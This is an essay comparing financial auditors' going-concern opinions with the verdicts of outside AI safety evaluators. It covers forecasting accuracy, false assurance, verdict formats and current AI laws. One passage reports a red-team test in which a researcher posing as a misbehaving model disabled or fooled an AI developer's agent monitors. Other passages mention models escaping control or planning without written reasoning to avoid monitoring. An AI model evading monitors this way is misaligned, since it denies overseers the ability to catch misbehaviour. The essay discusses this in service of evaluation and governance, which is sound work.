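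Bankers, financial analysts and the SEC disagreed. They wanted a clear signal from someone independent, because a company's notes were long and its own managers wrote them. The profession proposed abolishing the "subject to" opinion but dropped the plan after these objections. Canada took the Commission's side in 1980. The US adopted a compromise in 1981. Auditors did not have to look for threats to a company's survival, but they had to consider any they came across.

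Bank failures and political pressure then led the profession to adopt a new rule. Penn Square Bank in Oklahoma failed in July 1982, a few months after Peat Marwick, a predecessor of KPMG, had given it a clean report. The bank had hired Peat Marwick after its previous auditor qualified its opinion. From 1985 a House subcommittee under John Dingell held hearings on why auditors had not warned the public of such failures. In 1988 the profession adopted the rule that later became AS 2415, which requires auditors to consider at every audit whether there is substantial doubt about the company's ability to continue as a going concern. The Commission got part of what it wanted, because the same reforms abolished the "subject to" opinion and moved the warning into a separate paragraph.

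By 1988, nobody had shown that auditors were good at predicting failure, and early research had suggested that simple statistical models predicted it better. Later evidence supports each side on some points. Gold and Pelja found that companies with a warning were about nine times as likely to go bankrupt within a year as companies without one, so auditors can at least recognise weak companies. But the Commission was probably right that warnings ruin some companies. Research by Myers and colleagues also suggests that investors learn about the danger mainly from what managers disclose, as the Commission wanted.

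### Evidence for everyone, or a conclusion from a few

Cotra's view of AI evaluation is close to the Commission's view of auditing. Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can form their own views. Developers could then copy each other's safety methods. Outside researchers, who gain much less from faster AI development than the companies' employees do, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would be very hard if an evaluator investigated a company and published only a general judgment about risk.

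METR's August 2026 report on the break-in at Hugging Face came fairly close to this ideal. Cotra, who worked on it, wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of the incident would be "about as good as mine", although METR had not published its prompts or code. But the redactions in METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic left readers unable to replace METR's conclusion with their own.

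Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and that outsiders often need an expert to interpret them. They want evaluators to examine private information and publish conclusions that other people can rely on, as auditors do in other industries. Anthropic makes much the same argument. It says that some of its information could help malicious people, and that other details, such as how it trains its models, are commercially sensitive. It therefore argues that evaluators should see the information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

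The evidence from auditing gives this argument only modest support. Auditors also see private information, yet adding their opinions to a good statistical model increased the number of defaults it predicted by 4.4%. That increase was small partly because investors already had audited accounts, share prices and years of data on similar companies. People outside an AI developer have much less information, so an evaluator's conclusion could add more to what they know. In November 2026, for example, METR said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold that the company had publicly said they had not yet reached.

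Readers may also take an evaluator's silence as approval. This happens in auditing, and it could easily happen with AI models whose developers announce that an outside organisation tested them. METR has already had to correct a similar misunderstanding. It explained in a post about its auditing role that it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight, but that some people were confused about whether it was an auditor. An evaluator that always states a conclusion, even "we cannot tell", is less likely to be misunderstood in this way. The revised ISA 570 will test this idea in auditing by requiring a statement about going concern in nearly every report.

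### Is the science good enough?

Barnett and Thiergart wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. They accept that evaluations are useful for some purposes, such as showing a model's minimum capabilities. Evaluators could also assess how far people might misuse an existing model, but only if they were better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. They may well be better than amateurs, but a hostile government has its own experts and money. If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can also do nearly everything the evaluators can.

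Barnett and Thiergart think that current methods cannot reliably forecast the abilities of future models or rule out that a model has harmful tendencies. They add that evaluating a finished model for misalignment may be too late, because a powerful model could escape human control while the developer is training it or using it internally. Cotra also doubts forecasts, because AI systems might start improving themselves very quickly, which makes it hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even over a few months.

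Auditors' forecasts are also weak, since they have typically given no warning before 40% to 60% of US bankruptcies, but their warnings still give readers useful information. This record counters the claim that a forecast must be accurate in most cases before anyone should publish it. It does not show that AI evaluators' forecasts are informative too, because researchers learned this about auditors by comparing thousands of opinions with what happened, and they cannot do the same for verdicts about catastrophe.

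Barnett and Thiergart's argument also implies that evaluators can often support a warning better than a reassurance. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, the evaluator has strong evidence that it has a dangerous ability, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks that ability. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that test results can mark the latest point at which somebody must act, but warn against waiting for those results before acting.

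### Will people rely on it too much?

In October 2026, METR held that its work does not give assurance of safety. It describes its current approach as a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. Barnett and Thiergart similarly warn against mistaking an evaluation for a guarantee.

A favourable verdict from an evaluator as accurate as an auditor would justify only a little reassurance. In the earlier example of a thousand distressed companies, auditors warned about 55% of those that failed and about 20% of those that survived. If an AI evaluator had the same error rates, a reader who initially thought a model had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe should lower that estimate to about 1.1% after a favourable verdict, or raise it to about 5.3% after an unfavourable one. A developer's customers might instead take a favourable verdict to mean that there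 was no danger.

Written disclaimers probably do little to prevent false assurance. Auditing standards contain them, yet many depositors and investors still trusted Silicon Valley Bank's clean report. METR's disclaimers may work no better. If an evaluator published only warnings to avoid this problem, readers would start treating the absence of a warning as good news, as they do in auditing.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators should instead state how much confidence their work justifies. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, evaluators rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues consider the best current work to be at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for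 the leading developers, and think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

These levels would help distinguish between METR's reviews of Anthropic, since METR used the same name whether it had questioned staff in detail or read a single document. But a level describes how thoroughly the evaluators checked, not how likely a catastrophe is. An evaluator could be very sure that a developer had told the truth and still have little idea what the developer's next model would do.

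### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

An evaluator who calls a risk "low" is usually judging both how likely the harm is and how much risk people should tolerate. A 0.5% chance is low for rain on a wedding day but very high for an accident that would kill thousands of people. Evaluators have expertise in estimating likelihood, but no public mandate to decide how much risk is tolerable.

Several people doubt that the current evaluators have the standing for either. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to take in embedded evaluators, and pointed to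 the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Those supervisors, however, represent a government that can order a bank to change its behaviour, a power METR does not have over Anthropic.

Auditors do not decide whether a company should close, and investors decide for themselves how much risk to take after a going-concern opinion. A pension fund may sell its shares while a speculator buys them. But auditors' experience shows that other people can turn an opinion into a decision. If a loan contract treats the opinion as a breach, for example, the auditor may trigger early repayment without wanting to. An evaluator would have similar power if a law stopped developers from releasing any model the evaluator had judged unsafe.

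An evaluator can more easily separate estimating a risk from judging whether it is acceptable when somebody else has already chosen the acceptable level. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a MIRI series whose authors speak for themselves, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which describe how each company manages dangerous AI abilities. They found that no company stated how much remaining risk it would accept, so an evaluator of these companies has no published limit to compare an estimate with. If a government or developer set one, the evaluator could report whether the estimated risk was above it, and people who disagreed with the limit could argue with whoever had chosen it.

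### Forms a verdict could take

A yes-or-no verdict, like a going-concern opinion, is easy to act on and to count, but it doesn't show how close a case was to the threshold. An AI evaluator would also have to choose a threshold for harms that range from a costly cyberattack to human extinction.

Anthropic uses a scale of words to express likelihood in its August 2026 risk report. It judges severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely" on the basis of four claims, each weaker than that judgment. The claims based on earlier models and on the alignment assessment support only "unlikely", and those based on harmful training experiments and on the current models' training support only "somewhat unlikely".

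Whether these claims add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they rely on the same evidence. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each is the estimate someone starting at 50% would reach from that line of evidence alone. If the four lines of evidence are independent, the combined chance is just under 2%. If they all mostly reflect the same experience with Claude models, it could still be about 20%. Anthropic's wording is consistent with either figure, so an evaluator who repeats it does not tell readers which one to believe.

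Collman and colleagues want developers to publish numerical probabilities of catastrophic harm, even if some are guesses. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure and the chance at which it would stop. They also want the numbers to cover dangers that nobody has thought of, as well as known ones. Anthropic had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues replied that a lack of understanding did not justify the omission, though a well-supported estimate of a very small risk would.

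A number also makes disagreement easier to see, and Collman and colleagues think that drawing objections is partly the point of publishing one. An evaluator who knows very little can give a wide range. Even from a range of 0.1% to 10%, a government would learn that the evaluator cannot rule out a danger that most industries would consider intolerable. An evaluator with the same beliefs might instead say "low", which would conceal this.

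One criticism of METR's Frontier Risk Report is that it gave no probabilities. METR did not say whether "plausibly" meant a 10% or a 60% chance that agents could start a small rogue deployment, or how likely its forecast for the following months was to come true. METR might reply that it had no sound way to calculate these figures. But it had to compare the possibilities somehow to choose the word "plausibly", and it could have given readers the result as a rough range.

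Nobody can check the accuracy of a probability of catastrophe in a reasonable time. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, is easier to use because other researchers can criticise the method and repeat the measurement with later data.

A forecast of harm can depend on the safeguards in place. According to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026), one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for current models.

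That conclusion would no longer hold if Anthropic stopped monitoring what its agents write while they plan, or if its models learned to plan without writing anything down. AS 2415 does not allow an auditor to make a going-concern warning conditional, for the good reason that an investor cannot judge whether a bank will agree to a loan. Conditions about safeguards are different because the developer controls the safeguards. An evaluator inside the company can check whether the developer is meeting the conditions, and the developer can see from them which safeguards it must not remove.

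Stating that a model has crossed a threshold requires less forecasting. The evaluator reports that the model can already do something, or already speeds up research by a certain amount, and a developer or government has decided in advance what should follow. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators are better at showing that an ability exists than that it does not, which supports this form of verdict. They also suggest that test results can give people a shared reference point in debates about regulation.

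Breaching a loan covenant similarly gives the lender rights before anyone has decided whether the company will fail. But a borrower cannot rewrite a covenant alone, whereas Anthropic revised its own thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for automated research in August 2026. Readers can compare statements about a threshold over time only if its definition stays the same or an evaluator also reports the result under the old definition.

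Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They would combine occasional thorough assessments of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with new reviews after a release or a serious incident and automatic monitoring of the systems that change fastest.

A going-concern opinion keeps some predictive value after the year it covers, but an AI developer can start using a much more capable model the week after an evaluator reports. An expiry date would stop the developer from citing an old verdict as if it were current, though it would not make the verdict more accurate. The date would also make an evaluator's silence easier to interpret, since everyone could see that the last verdict had lapsed without being replaced.

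An evaluator can combine these forms, for example by giving a probability that applies only while certain safeguards are in place and expires after three months.

### One conclusion, written three ways

In its November 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. It did not put a number on "low" or "plausible", or say how long the judgment would last. The following versions of that judgment are illustrations with invented numbers and conditions. METR did not write or endorse them.

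*Illustration 1, with probabilities:* "We estimate a 0.1% to 1% chance that the models of 15 July will cause a catastrophe through automated research by 15 July 2027. We also estimate a 70% chance that our main analysis, repeated in May 2027 with the data then available, will show that progress had at least doubled by July 2026."

Readers could compare the first estimate with any limit that a government had set, but a year without a catastrophe would hardly test it. They could score the second in May 2027. If the new analysis showed at least a doubling, METR's Brier score would be 0.09; otherwise it would be 0.49. Readers would learn little about METR's skill from one such forecast, but they would learn more from twenty or thirty.

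*Illustration 2, with safeguards:* "The risk is low as long as Anthropic's staff approve every large training run, Anthropic monitors the written reasoning of all agents that do research, and AI progress at the company stays below three times its earlier rate. If any of these conditions fails, we withdraw this opinion."

An evaluator with access to the company could check these conditions every week, without waiting for anything to go wrong. The public could check them only if Anthropic had to report a breach or let METR report it. If a catastrophe happened while all three conditions held, METR could not argue that the case fell outside its verdict.

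Illustration 3 has a threshold and an expiry date: "The models of 15 July had probably crossed the early warning threshold as Anthropic defined it in August 2026. This opinion expires on 5 February 2027 or on the day Anthropic starts using a more capable model internally, whichever comes first."

Anyone could check the date, so if Anthropic cited the opinion in March, a journalist could point out that it had lapsed. Checking the other condition would again depend on the company disclosing what it was using. "Probably" also commits METR to a chance above 50%, which "plausible" does not, though later data might not show whether progress had slightly more or slightly less than doubled.

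All three versions would be more useful than the original to somebody who wanted to hold METR accountable for its judgment, but they would be riskier for METR. A developer could use one wrong forecast to attack it, and journalists might report only the highest number in a range. METR could reduce the damage by publishing its reasoning, so readers could see whether a bad result came from poor judgment or bad luck.

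### What the law requires

Current laws mostly leave the judgment about future risk to the developer. The table shows who makes that judgment under two state laws, a European code and Amodei's proposal for new US legislation.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who judges future risk | Role of outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | The developer | Test the riskiest models, with some exceptions |
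| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer | None required; the developer must disclose how far it used them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The developer | No duty to forecast risk |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal from November 2026 | The developer, with a government power to block training | Test models and work inside the company |

The EU Code of July 2025 has the most detailed rules on forecasting. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs the Code must estimate how likely and how severe the main risks are, and may express the result in numbers or words. Before releasing a model, the developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable under criteria it has set itself. It must justify that decision in a report to the EU's AI Office and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification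 would no longer hold. This is close to a conditional verdict, although the developer gives it and the public may see only a summary.

The Code also requires each signatory to forecast capabilities by estimating when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model as well, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator, but the Code does not require them to state how likely a catastrophe is.

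SB 53 relies more on publication. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must summarise its assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" but gives no probability, so developers may disagree about what those words mean as much as auditors disagree about "substantial doubt".

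The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer's public statements therefore have legal consequences, as a company's accounts do, but the law does not require an independent person to check them before publication.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. The legislature's original version would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", so someone would have had to decide before each release whether the risk was unreasonable. The amended law focuses instead on disclosure, and will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

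Laws of this kind depend heavily on what developers' frameworks contain. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new legislation increasingly treats the frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. They assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, to find out what each company had committed to. If a framework has no measurable commitments, a developer can follow it without telling anyone how much risk it is taking.

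Developers have also made voluntary promises. Anthropic reports that it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Amodei's outline, published in November 2026 as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would go further than any of these rules. It would require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside the company. The government could block training it considered too risky. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators would supply evidence, but officials would have to decide whether to stop a training run before anyone knew what the finished model could do.
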